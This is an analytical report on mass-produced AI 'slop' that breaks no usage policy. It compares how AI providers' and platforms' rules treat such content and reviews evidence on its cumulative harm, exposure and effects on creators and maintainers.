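# Governing AI uses that are harmful yet fall within usage policies

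## Harm without a broken rule

Companies that develop generative AI models publish usage policies that prohibit uses such as fraud and making sexual images of children. Some uses break none of these rules and are not meant to harm anyone, but they do damage once enough people do the same thing. The main example is the low-effort articles, videos, songs, reports and messages that people make with AI and post in bulk. This material is usually called AI slop, though researchers disagree about exactly what the term covers.

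Two kinds of company have to deal with these permitted but harmful uses. An AI provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops a model and offers it to users or to other businesses. A platform, such as YouTube, Spotify or Amazon, hosts, ranks or sells content. Each has its own rules, and a person can follow both sets and still contribute to the harm.

Roytburg (2025), in *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire*, profiled Adavia Davis, who was running five active YouTube channels with about two hours of oversight a day. The most lucrative, "Boring History", offers documentaries of up to six hours for people to fall asleep to. Anthropic's model Claude produces the scripts and visuals, the voice company ElevenLabs supplies the narration, and software built by Davis's business partner automates most of the rest. A finished video can cost as little as $60. Davis said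 the network got about 2 million views a day and brought in $40,000 to $60,000 a month, and Roytburg saw payout records that fit those figures.

No step in this process clearly breaks a rule. A history teacher might request a script about medieval peasants, and the hundredth such request looks like the first. YouTube allows AI-generated videos that follow its rules, according to *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026). The nearest thing to a prohibition is in YouTube's conditions for sharing advertising income, which exclude "mass-produced or repetitive" content and apply to a channel as a whole. These conditions govern only payment, and YouTube removes videos under separate rules. When YouTube renamed this exclusion "inauthentic content" in July 2025, it said such material had never qualified for payment, but Davis's channels were still earning at the end of that year.

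This mostly harms other people who make history videos. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, summarize reporting by the news site 404 Media on the "boring history" genre. Pete Kelly, who runs the channel History Time, complained that a newcomer can now do in a day what used to take six months, and get the facts wrong. Another long-running history channel, The French Whisperer, lost roughly 60 percent of its views in a year. Its creator blames AI videos. That is plausible but unproven, since views fall for many reasons, and even if it is true, no single AI video caused the loss.

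### Misuse within the terms of service

Marchal, Xu and colleagues described this category in *Generative AI Misuse* (June 2024), as part of a broader study. They worked at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, which both provides AI and owns a platform, YouTube. Earlier work had relied heavily on hypothetical scenarios, and they wanted to know what people were actually doing. They collected reports with a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and with a manual keyword search of the press. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. Two authors independently read each report and recorded the tactics it described, such as impersonating someone or automating output on a large scale, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. Where the reporting allowed, they also inferred the goal, making what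 they call an "educated guess".

Manipulating opinion was the most common goal, at 27%, followed by making money at 21% and fraud at 18%. Marchal and colleagues present these as shares of cases, but the table behind them counts tactics, 249 in all, so a case that combined several tactics weighs more than a case with one. The order of the goals may well stay the same if each case were counted once, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

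Most of the misuse took little skill. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used the tools' ordinary capabilities and did not attack the model itself. Among these cases, Marchal and colleagues noticed lower-level uses that were often "neither overtly malicious" nor in explicit breach of the tools' terms.

Content farming is the plainest example. Private individuals and some small companies mass-produced poor articles, books and product advertisements and placed them on sites such as Amazon and Etsy. Political candidates or their supporters also used AI to improve a candidate's image without disclosing it. The staff of an Argentine presidential candidate circulated pictures of him as a soldier in battle, some in the style of Soviet posters. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff filled her campaign website with favourable news stories that a model had invented, which is closer to plain deception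 than the other cases. Marchal and colleagues call a third group of cases digital resurrections. In February 2024 two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for action on guns. TikTok creators, who said they wanted to "raise awareness", had dead and missing children narrate what had happened to them. The dead cannot consent to this, but the cause may be good, so a rule against malicious use does not obviously apply.

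The size of the group is unclear. The 21% for making money includes content farms but also services that sell fake nude images of real women, which providers generally forbid. Marchal and colleagues give rough descriptions instead of counts, saying that content farming was prevalent among people seeking profit, undisclosed image-making was less prevalent, and digital resurrection was marginal. Their account of the damage is mostly a forecast that people will grow more sceptical of everything online, spend more effort on checking, and have a harder time finding good information.

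Press reports are a poor way to measure this category. Journalists favour sensational stories, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that cases with less noticeable harm may go unreported. A thousand dull articles about houseplants are such a case, so the sample probably understates mass-produced, unremarkable content relative to deepfakes of politicians. It also stops in early 2024, before today's video tools existed.

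### The middle of the funnel

On March 5, 2026, Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics and the Hewlett Foundation held a one-day meeting on slop. The participant list in the institute's *“AI Slop” and the Information Ecosystem* includes staff of OpenAI, Instagram and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, alongside academics and journalists. In a breakout session, participants drew what they called the Slop Funnel, which Weedon and colleagues published that June.

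The funnel sorts AI-made content by intent and by how concentrated the harm is. The wide end holds creative and productive work, such as art, writing and office documents. Next comes slop, low-quality content that people mass-produce to win attention and that often does no explicit harm. Below that is content made to do harm, such as election misinformation, which the participants thought was arguably no longer slop. The narrow end holds scams, harassment and sexual abuse material. Permitted but harmful uses fall largely in the slop band.

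Responsibility is clearest at the narrow end, where everyone expects platforms to act, even if they do it badly. In the slop band, a moderator reviewing a single video may find little to object to. Weedon and colleagues point out that a platform may try to fit different varieties of slop into its existing content categories, which splits one problem among several teams and delays any joint response. The harm also falls on people such as a reader who takes longer to check a claim, a journalist with more to verify, or someone whose search results have got slightly worse. They may never connect it with a particular video, so often nobody complains.

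Some participants thought the funnel was too narrow because it leaves out harm from content that no algorithm promotes, such as "workslop", the padded AI-written documents that waste colleagues' time. They also worried that a definition based on what platforms can easily measure would miss where the burden falls.

Producers also do not stay in one band. Weedon and colleagues describe a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who spent late 2025 making AI clips on a phone, including a man turning into a snake and lions attacking pedestrians in Paris. His best earner, a clip of a man putting his head into a futuristic haircutting machine, brought in about €10. In December he switched to fake news bulletins and made one about a coup in France. It drew over 12 million views on Facebook, Meta refused to take it down, and he earned €7. Judged by its content, the coup video belongs much further down the funnel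 than the snake video, though his tools and his wish to earn a little money had not changed.

### How small harms add up

Cumulative harm is harm that comes from the total of many acts, each of which does little or none alone. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who spoke at the Columbia meeting, used reviews to illustrate it: one fake review can be irrelevant, while 10,000 are a different problem. In the simplest model the total is a product of three numbers:

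total harm = number of items × people reached per item × harm per person

The podcast company Inception Point AI provides real values for two of them. According to Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025), each episode costs about $1 to make and turns a profit once 20 people listen. TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* reports that the eight-person company has at least 175,000 episodes and 12 million downloads, or about 69 per episode.

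Suppose, for illustration, that each download wastes one minute of somebody's time. An episode then wastes 69 minutes, spread over 69 people, none of whom would complain. A week's output, which cost $3,000 to make, wastes about 3,450 hours, or as much time as 86 people spend working full time for a week.

This result depends mostly on the invented minute. The company's episodes include local weather and pollen reports, its network has 400,000 subscribers, and some of those listeners presumably find what they want. If the average listener gains a little, the same multiplication produces a large benefit. Disputes about slop often depend on this third number, which is tiny, differs from person to person, and is very hard to observe.

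The arithmetic illustrates the effect of cost fairly well. If 20 listeners cover $1, each is worth about five cents. At that rate, an episode that cost $500 to make would need 10,000 listeners to break even, so nobody would make one for an audience of 69. Cheap generation removes the need for a large audience. Weedon and colleagues describe this as arbitrage, because the advertising income from a piece of content can be small and still exceed the cost of making it.

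The formula leaves out the effects of crowding. A volunteer who reviews submissions can handle ten bad ones a day but may give up at a hundred, and a human-made video can lose its place in the feeds of people who never watched the AI videos. The formula also treats the producer as one firm, though much of the volume comes from imitators. Tang and Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, found hundreds of TikTok videos of animals doing a "motorbike dance" made from the same AI template, with some accounts posting dozens a day. Davis told Roytburg that scores of copycats appeared within days of a promotional video showing how the history documentaries were made.

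Acting against individual producers is therefore a weak remedy. The video-editing company Kapwing, whose figures Roytburg quotes, estimated that YouTube channels devoted entirely to slop earn $117 million a year. Davis's revenue of roughly $700,000 a year would be about 0.6% of that. Removing him would hardly change the total, and most producers earn less.

### Who makes it and who spreads it

The distance between the company that generates content and the company that distributes it varies a good deal. Weedon and colleagues distinguish four arrangements.

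| Arrangement | Examples | How content reaches an audience |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems | ChatGPT and Instagram; Claude and Reddit | A person generates content in one place and uploads it in another, where the platform only ranks and distributes it |
| Platforms with built-in tools | TikTok's AI filters, Instagram's AI stickers | A person makes content inside the platform and decides what to do with it |
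| Hybrids of AI and social media | Grok inside X, Meta's AI posting tools | Generation and ranking share infrastructure, so output can spread very quickly |
| AI-native feeds | Meta's Vibes, OpenAI's Sora app | AI-made content is the main supply of the feed |

Davis's business is a rather extreme example of separate systems. Anthropic receives requests for scripts, ElevenLabs receives text to read aloud, and YouTube receives finished videos. None of them automatically sees the whole chain. A company that both generates and distributes content is better placed to see it, but may have less reason to object. For example, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors in October 2025 that AI-made content would define the next generation of social media.

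Audiences have so far been less interested in feeds made up entirely of synthetic content. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, about six months after launching it. Downloads had fallen by nearly 75 percent from their November peak, and the app was costing roughly $1 million a day. Weedon and colleagues suggest that synthetic content does well when it is mixed with human work and struggles on its own. Sora is limited evidence for this, though, because it is one product with unusually high running costs, and the public was already souring on AI.

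The arrangement also affects what a company can do. Besides leaving a video alone or deleting it, a platform can demote it, keeping it online but showing it to fewer people in feeds, search or recommendations, or demonetise it, ending its share of advertising or royalty income. A provider whose customers publish elsewhere has no feed to rank and no advertising income to withhold. It has to act on what it supplies, by refusing requests, limiting their volume, raising the price or marking the output so that a platform can recognise it later.

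## What usage policies forbid and what they leave open

A usage policy is part of a contract. The provider writes it into its terms of service or a model's licence, and a customer who breaks it can lose access. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and identified 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited.

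The developers differed widely in how many prohibited uses they named. Anthropic named 69, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the business-writing company Writer 14. These counts measure detail more than strictness, because Klyman counted a prohibition only if the policy's wording nearly matched the category, and one broad sentence against deception can prohibit as much as ten specific clauses. Of the 30 developers, 26 explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and 26 prohibited harassment. Only nine mentioned political content, and four mentioned plagiarism. Most of these prohibitions concern what a piece of content contains or what its maker intends, and a dull but accurate article about houseplants would violate none of them.

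### Clauses that could cover mass production

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, address the subject in one line, forbidding "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". OpenAI doesn't define these words there. The next line forbids political campaigning and lobbying outright. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarizes the latest changes and includes nothing about spam or volume.

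Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026 and is much longer. It prohibits "the generation or distribution of spam", again without defining spam. A new section covers fake accounts, fake reviews, hidden sponsorship and networks of supposedly independent websites that conceal a common source. Anthropic wrote in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it had seen state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its rules against this already existed but were scattered across several sections.

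One Anthropic clause could go further than the rest by forbidding customers from using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Someone who disguises mass-produced videos so that YouTube will pay for them might break Anthropic's rules as well as YouTube's. Openly uploading a video that YouTube then declines to pay for is harder to call circumvention.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on December 17, 2024, lists spam with phishing and malware in a section on the security of online services, which suggests Google had attacks in mind more than dull articles. Four of the policy's five clauses on misleading content apply only if the person acts "in order to deceive". One of the four forbids claiming that a human alone created AI-generated content, but a producer who never mentions AI makes no such claim.

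Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but Meta attaches rules to their use. The *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy* (July 2024) prohibits spam, impersonation and false online engagement such as fake reviews, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (April 2025) sets similar rules. Meta cannot see what people generate on their own computers, so these rules work mostly as a warning. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause for Meta's own services under which users must not "send spam", wording that fits messages better than videos.

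ConductAtlas also quotes the rules of the image generator Midjourney, without giving their date. Midjourney forbids images for political campaigns and images meant to deceive or defraud people. The larger companies' rules also focus on politics and deception.

### From kinds of business to kinds of conduct

Providers used to regulate bulk writing more directly. OpenAI's policy changelog shows that in February 2021 the company clarified that customers could not build "Tweet and Instagram generators". Developers then also had to submit their applications for approval. In October 2022 OpenAI let them launch without waiting for approval and adopted what it called an "outcomes-based approach". Two weeks later it stopped requiring registration and said it would monitor for violations instead.

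Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. *Updating our usage policy* (2024) announced that Anthropic was merging a list called "Prohibited Business Cases" into a single set of rules for everyone. The current policy does not prohibit any line of business as a category, including content farms, as long as the customer follows the rules.

Anthropic has also dropped the requirement that came closest to addressing unattended mass production of content. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the November 2026 policy with the one it replaced. The older policy classed publishing automatically generated content for an outside audience as a high-risk use, so a human had to review the content and the customer had to disclose that AI was involved. The new list of high-risk uses omits it. Someone who publishes hundreds of automated articles under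 their own name now faces fewer obligations than a year ago, although the ban on spreading them across a network of sites posing as unrelated is more explicit.

Klyman complained in 2024 that developers rarely said how they enforced their policies. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a little more information, reporting that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. The total does not show how many of those accounts were used to mass-produce anything.

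### Why the gaps arise

The main difficulty is that the same output can be useful or harmful depending on where it goes, which the provider usually has to guess from the text. A shop with a thousand products needs a thousand product descriptions, but someone running a website that exists to collect advertising income may request a thousand texts that look much the same. The paid staff of one software project may welcome a batch of bug reports that would exhaust the two volunteers who run another.

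A single request also doesn't show how many articles a customer is producing. An automated check can recognise instructions for a weapon from the text alone, but it can count a customer's articles only if the provider links that customer's requests.

Usage policies apply to each customer separately, so even perfect monitoring of every customer would not prevent harm that many customers cause together. For example, no sensible limit on one person's output would stop a large number of imitators who each make a few videos a month.

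Intent does not separate the cases well either. The people who post animal videos for a few euros want views, like most people who post videos. Rules that apply only to people who mean to deceive protect parody, fiction and honest mistakes, but they also exempt most producers of slop.

### Persuasion leaves the list of tracked risks

OpenAI used to assess the risk of one kind of diffuse harm, persuasion, before releasing a model. Its Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests new models for severe risks. The first version, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the model's capacity to act on its own. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that still scored above "medium" in any of these areas after safeguards.

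In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. It said it would handle persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the revised framework, OpenAI would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

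Cumulative harm from ordinary content will rarely meet that standard. It builds up slowly, it is hard to measure, and people can partly undo it by deleting or demoting the material. The change therefore left diffuse harms to rules that OpenAI enforces after release, one customer at a time. OpenAI can close a campaign consultant's account under such a rule, but the rule gives the company no reason to delay a model that millions of people will use to make legal but tiresome content.

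For slop in particular, the loss of the old category seems modest. The category concerned how well a model could change minds, and a six-hour documentary for people to fall asleep to is not meant to persuade anyone. A model with unremarkable persuasive ability could still have made such videos almost free to produce.

### Five uses under three policies

The table applies the current wording of three policies to five uses. To keep the cases comparable, suppose that:

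- The articles appear on one website with a named owner.
- The candidate's own campaign makes the portrait, which flatters him and carries no AI label.
- An advocacy group has permission to use its supporters' names, but has AI write each letter to read as that supporter's own words.
- The children's videos are repetitive but suitable for their audience.
- The person sending the bug reports sincerely believes them, though most are wrong.

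The companies' own reviewers might read some of these clauses differently.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic's *Usage Policy* | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand product articles | Unclear: "spam" | Unclear: "spam" | Unclear: "spam", listed as a security threat |
| An undisclosed campaign portrait | Forbidden: "political campaigning" | Unclear: "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts" | Unclear: "misleading claims related to governmental or democratic processes" |
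| Ten thousand letters to legislators | Forbidden: "lobbying" | Forbidden: messages to officials at scale that "conceal their artificial origin" | Unclear: claiming that content "was created solely by a human" |
| Five hundred children's videos | Permitted: the rules for minors bar only unsuitable content | Permitted: no clause fits, unless the maker evades a platform's terms | Permitted: no clause fits |
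| Two hundred mistaken bug reports | Unclear: "spam" | Unclear: "spam", or submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution" | Unclear: "interference with, or disruption to" others' services |

Nine of the 15 answers are unclear, and all three clear prohibitions concern politics. OpenAI's ban on campaigning would apply to the portrait even if the campaign labelled it. Under Anthropic's rules, the answer depends on what the picture leads people to believe. A painting of the candidate in a heroic pose is probably allowed, but a realistic photograph of him in a war he never fought in probably isn't.

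Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the word "spam". It usually means unwanted messages sent in bulk, which would exclude an article posted on a website. People who work on search engines also use it for pages written to crowd the results, which would include many product articles. The children's videos are permitted here under the usual meaning, since nobody sends them to anyone. A provider that counted any repetitive bulk content as spam would forbid them.

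The differences between companies also limit what any one policy can achieve. An advocacy group that OpenAI turns away can try Google, and Klyman found that 12 of the 30 developers released their main models for anyone to download.

### A rule against low-quality bulk output

The simplest remedy would be to add a rule to each policy, such as "do not mass-produce low-quality content for publication". At present, an employee who wants to stop a customer from publishing ten thousand near-identical articles has to call them spam, and the customer can reasonably answer that nobody received an unwanted message. An explicit rule would warn customers in advance and give staff firmer grounds for acting. Platforms could also cite it when reporting a producer to the company that supplied the model.

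The rule would add little clarity unless someone could define "low-quality". Retailers, translators, weather services and publishers who need image descriptions for blind readers all produce text in bulk, and some of it is clumsy. Dropping the quality test would mean that all of them break the rule, but keeping it would require someone to judge whether, for example, a bedtime video about medieval peasants is good enough. A numerical limit would be easier to apply, but producers could split their work across accounts, and large legitimate customers would need exemptions.

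Vagueness also makes selective enforcement likely. Klyman observed that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. In the older policy that Rijo compared with the new one, Anthropic said it might act if it "learned" of a violation; it now says it may act if it suspects one. Anthropic has also added warnings and usage limits as possible responses, which should make some mistakes less harmful, and OpenAI lets customers appeal. Even so, if thousands of ordinary customers were technically in breach, a provider could act against almost any of them, and it would be tempted to start with those who had attracted bad publicity. This is a prediction, since no provider has tried such a rule at scale.

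The best available evidence on how a broad ban affects legitimate work comes from political content. Anthropic long prohibited all lobbying and campaign material because it did not know how AI would affect elections. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company said users had told it that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. It narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and to the targeting of voters, and in November 2026 Rijo found that it had also removed the specific ban on personalized targeting. Anthropic gave no figures for the legitimate work it had blocked, and companies have commercial reasons to relax their rules. Still, political content is easier to recognise than low-quality content, so a ban on low-quality content would probably block more people by mistake.

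Providers could make narrower changes, such as defining spam and stating whether it includes material that people publish as well as material they send. They could also name the places that need protection. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a guide for customers whose AI systems carry out tasks on their own, already does this under the heading "scaled abuse". It forbids spamming government services, emergency systems and crisis helplines, and reporting people or content in bulk through abuse-reporting systems. Anthropic could add volunteer bug trackers to that list in one line, and customers would understand it.

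Anthropic could also bring back its requirement of human review for automated publishing. That rule concerned how people work, so nobody had to judge the quality of the result. But compliance would be hard to verify, and token review could easily satisfy the rule. For example, Adavia Davis's two hours of oversight a day, spread across five YouTube channels, might count.

Of these options, a definition of spam and a list of protected destinations seem clearly better than a general ban on low-quality output, because they would settle some of the unclear cases with little burden on legitimate users. They would help most with the bug reports and perhaps the product articles. The children's videos would remain permitted, so a provider that wanted fewer of them would have to use something other than a prohibition.

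## Deciding whether a permitted use does enough harm to act on

A company that decides against banning mass-produced content can still demote it, stop paying for it or make it more expensive to produce. These measures cost money and sometimes penalize people whose content is harmless, so the company needs to know whether a permitted use does enough harm to justify them. It must first distinguish harmful bulk content from harmless bulk content. Then it must measure how many people the harmful content reaches, whether other producers lose work or income, and how much extra checking people have to do.

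### A test that does not depend on quality

Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its 2025 word of the year, defines it as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity with AI. Applying that definition requires someone to judge quality, which is also why a ban on low-quality output is so hard to write. In *40 posts tagged “slop”*, the software developer Simon Willison focuses instead on how the content reaches its audience, using the word for AI-generated material that is "both unrequested and unreviewed".

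Two law professors at Boston University have developed a fuller test along these lines. Silbey and Hartzog, in *AI Slop*, a draft from September 2026, describe three features, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree:

- Negligible exertion: the producer put little thought, revision or judgement into the output.
- Asymmetrical imposition: the recipient has to do the work that the producer skipped, for example by reading a report twice and correcting its errors.
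- Domain degradation: in large amounts and over time, the output damages the practices of a field, such as academic publishing.

A polished report can fail this test if nobody is prepared to vouch for it, even though a clumsy first draft can pass. HaystackID, a legal-technology company that republished a detailed account of the professors' draft, mentions that they consider automated earthquake alerts and low-stakes live translation acceptable. Nobody puts much effort into a single alert, and the people who receive it suffer if it is wrong. But they could not produce the information themselves, and the alerts do not damage any field.

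Of the five uses compared earlier, the two hundred mistaken bug reports most clearly do enough harm to act on. Volunteers spend days on reports that took the sender minutes, and a project that receives enough of them may stop trusting reports from strangers. Adavia Davis's six-hour history documentaries are harder to judge. He puts little effort into each one, but a viewer who falls asleep to it has little to correct. Judging whether they degrade history on YouTube requires looking beyond a single video to how many there are, how often they are wrong and whether they drive out people such as Pete Kelly.

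Domain degradation best distinguishes slop from useful automation, and a company can assess it only by looking at a whole platform or field. Effort is a weaker guide because, as MINT Research's literature review *AI Slop* points out, outsiders can rarely observe it, and doing something with less effort is generally good.

### What editors and users object to

Judgments of quality would be easier to defend if experts agreed on them. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people from fields including journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop, and grouped the answers into seven qualities: information density, relevance, factual accuracy, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some by human journalists, and short AI answers to search queries. They said whether each text was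 slop, then marked passages that had problems with any of the seven qualities.

Any two editors overlapped by 65 to 80% in the passages they marked, but they disagreed about whether an article was slop overall. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa tends to understate agreement when one answer is uncommon, and the editors called only about a third of the articles slop. A statistic that corrects for this still gave only 0.12 to 0.42.

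Each of the seven faults made editors more likely to call a text slop, and the strongest predictors were irrelevance, low density and poor tone. These three are also among the four faults on which the editors agreed least. On the corrected statistic, agreement was 0.76 for factual accuracy, 0.22 for relevance and 0.20 for tone, so an editor can expect colleagues to agree that a claim is false but not that a text is pointless.

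Software did no better, as standard text measurements failed to capture the editors' preferences and the reasoning models that Shaib and colleagues tried in 2025 could not reliably identify slop. Newer models may come closer to one editor's judgement, but no model can agree with three editors who disagree with one another. A company that acted against individual articles based on such ratings would largely be enforcing somebody's taste.

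Ordinary users have a wider range of complaints. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", written between January 2023 and October 2025. The most common complaint, found in 305 of them, was about defects in the content. These included misshapen bodies and incoherent plots, but also cruelty, such as videos of kittens in a blender. Only 35 objected to content because a machine had made it. Platforms were blamed for promoting slop in 110, and some users had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times without getting rid of it. In 68, people said they enjoyed it.

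The sample probably understates enjoyment. Li and Banks drew it partly from forums devoted to AI failures, and people who like AI cat videos may never call them slop.

The complaints also call for different responses. A platform can deal with animal cruelty under its ordinary content rules. A filter could satisfy people who dislike AI as such, but their dislike doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The complaint about the "not interested" button is closest to what Silbey and Hartzog mean by imposition, and a platform can check it by counting how often it shows people more of what they have rejected.

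### The argument that people want it

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede et al., 2026) argues that slop meets a real demand. Everyone would enjoy some things that nobody makes because their audiences are too small to cover the cost. When the cost falls almost to zero, somebody can serve those audiences, and the result can be worth having even if it isn't very good. Inception Point's local pollen reports fit this description.

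They also argue from history that work dismissed as low quality can later be valued. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg called Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings kitsch, meaning poor, formulaic imitations of real culture. People now call those songs the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has his own museum. An essay in Scientific American also cites the hack writers of London's Grub Street, where Samuel Johnson made his early living, and the roughly 8,000 five-cent cinemas operating by 1908. Those cinemas showed a lot of rubbish but helped to build the film industry.

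Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that Kommers and colleagues take the demand for slop as given. Platforms design their services to keep people consuming, so the companies that profit from slop have partly created the demand for it. People other than the one typing the prompt also bear several harms, including environmental damage, loss of privacy and damage to the communities that creative people depend on.

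Much of the reply by Nishal and colleagues concerns one example from Kommers and colleagues, in which a child would enjoy a video of their own father dancing in his underwear, which AI can make without the father's help. Nishal and colleagues object that a joke for one viewer is not mass-produced, that it has an obvious message, and that nobody asked the father. They also point out that critics' past mistakes about popular culture would equally support a kinder view of spam.

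These objections seem right, and they leave the historical argument weak. Grub Street writers also had to pay for paper and printing, as MINT Research notes, which limited how much they could publish. But the economic argument does not depend on the dancing father example. It works well for cheap local or specialist information that people seek out.

The point about manufactured demand applies just as much to human-made videos in the same feeds, so it is a poor reason to single out AI content. It is still a good reason to distrust view counts as evidence of benefit. A platform can better judge what people want by separating the videos they searched for or returned to from those that played automatically.

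A mistake could be most serious with political satire. Li and Banks mention a genre called authority satire, in which AI videos on TikTok and Instagram show powerful people as toddlers. One clip that Reddit users praised showed Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank. Such videos can be quick to make, crude and unrequested, so they would score badly on effort and on most measures of quality. But satire has often been crude, and AI lets people make it who can't afford an animator or can't safely protest in public. A company applying the test of domain degradation here would have to decide what degrades political debate, and few people would trust it to decide neutrally.

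People in power can use the same tools. Kommers and colleagues note that a dictator could use slop to produce enough propaganda to stay popular. Rules against fake accounts and hidden coordination can address such a campaign without anyone having to judge the quality of its content. It therefore makes sense to exempt openly political work from any measure based on effort or quality, and to rely on rules against deception instead.

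### Uploads compared with listening

AI content's exposure share, meaning its share of all views, plays or reads, is usually a better guide to how much it affects an audience than its share of uploads. Alarming figures about AI content are often based on uploads. The French music service Deezer publishes both shares.

In April 2026, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks were arriving each day, about 44% of uploads. They received only 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer judged that up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had manipulated the play counts. If that proportion still held, genuine listening to AI music came to:

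1% to 3% of streams × 15% genuine = 0.15% to 0.45% of streams

That is less than one play in 200. The same page gives an older fraud figure of up to 70%, which would double the result but still leave it under 1%.

AI's share of uploads and its share of streams are not quite comparable, because uploads include only new tracks while streams cover the whole catalogue. Most new human-made songs also get few listeners, so a fairer comparison would use AI's share of plays among recent releases. Still, most of the AI tracks are never played. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) puts the number of AI tracks detected since January 2025 at more than 42 million.

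Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that uploads of AI tracks had grown further by the summer, to about 90,000 a day, and made up more than half of all uploads at the June peak. AI tracks still accounted for between 1 and 3% of streams, while 8% of all streams were fraudulent in 2025. Even if AI tracks drew 3% of streams and all of those streams were fraudulent, they would account for only about a third of that fraud.

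The main difficulty is that the low listening figures may reflect Deezer's own policy as much as listeners' tastes. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of recommendations and editorial playlists, and it credits this policy for the low figures. It also licenses its detector to other companies, so it benefits if people believe both that there are many AI tracks and that its technology can limit their spread.

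People who join Deezer from other services give a rough idea of how common AI-generated tracks are in playlists elsewhere. Deezer (2026) looked at over 53,000 people who joined in October and found that nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

The 57% sounds like heavy exposure, but one track is enough to count. Suppose that everyone's playlists hold 500 tracks and that AI tracks are scattered among them at random. If only 0.17% of tracks were AI-made, the share of people with at least one would be:

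1 − (1 − 0.0017)^500 ≈ 57%

AI tracks probably cluster in some people's playlists, which would make the average higher, but the figure could still reflect very little listening.

Web articles show a similar gap between what is published and what people are likely to see. Graphite, an agency that helps companies rank in search engines, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles and estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new ones. Among articles that appeared in Google's results, it put the AI share at about 14%.

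For short videos, exposure may be higher. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and recorded the first 500 Shorts it was shown. Kapwing classed 104 (21%) as AI-generated. This is closer to what a viewer experiences than a count of uploads, but it comes from one account with no viewing history, and regular users may see much more or much less.

### Lost work and extra checking

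Even a high exposure share does not prove that anyone has lost an audience, because people may be watching more in total. Music streaming income is an exception because, as WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains, streaming services pay royalties from a finite pool, so a payment to one track leaves less for the rest. If every genuine play earned the same, AI tracks with 0.45% of streams would take about 0.45% of the pool. The average musician would hardly notice this loss, but it could be larger in genres such as background music if AI tracks are concentrated there.

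In some cases, finding out who was harmed and by how much requires a comparison with people whom AI affected less. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with two groups of sites. These were Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

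That is good evidence of displacement, but the likely cause was programmers asking ChatGPT privately instead of posting, rather than slop. They presumably gained from faster answers, while everyone else lost a public archive of solutions.

A closer parallel is an online image marketplace that began admitting AI-generated pictures, which Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. The total number of images for sale rose sharply, while the number of human-made ones fell. Buyers benefited from the wider choice, but artists who did not use AI lost out. Whether a company should prevent this kind of loss is a question of values, since society usually allows cheaper products to displace more expensive ones. The case for acting is stronger if buyers also end up worse off, for example because they can no longer find accurate work.

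The work of checking is easier to observe, because the people who do it often keep a queue. HaystackID gives figures for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The share of curl's security reports that described a real vulnerability fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. Its maintainers therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real vulnerability to reading more than 20. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, attributes the change to AI, although he did not count AI-generated reports separately.

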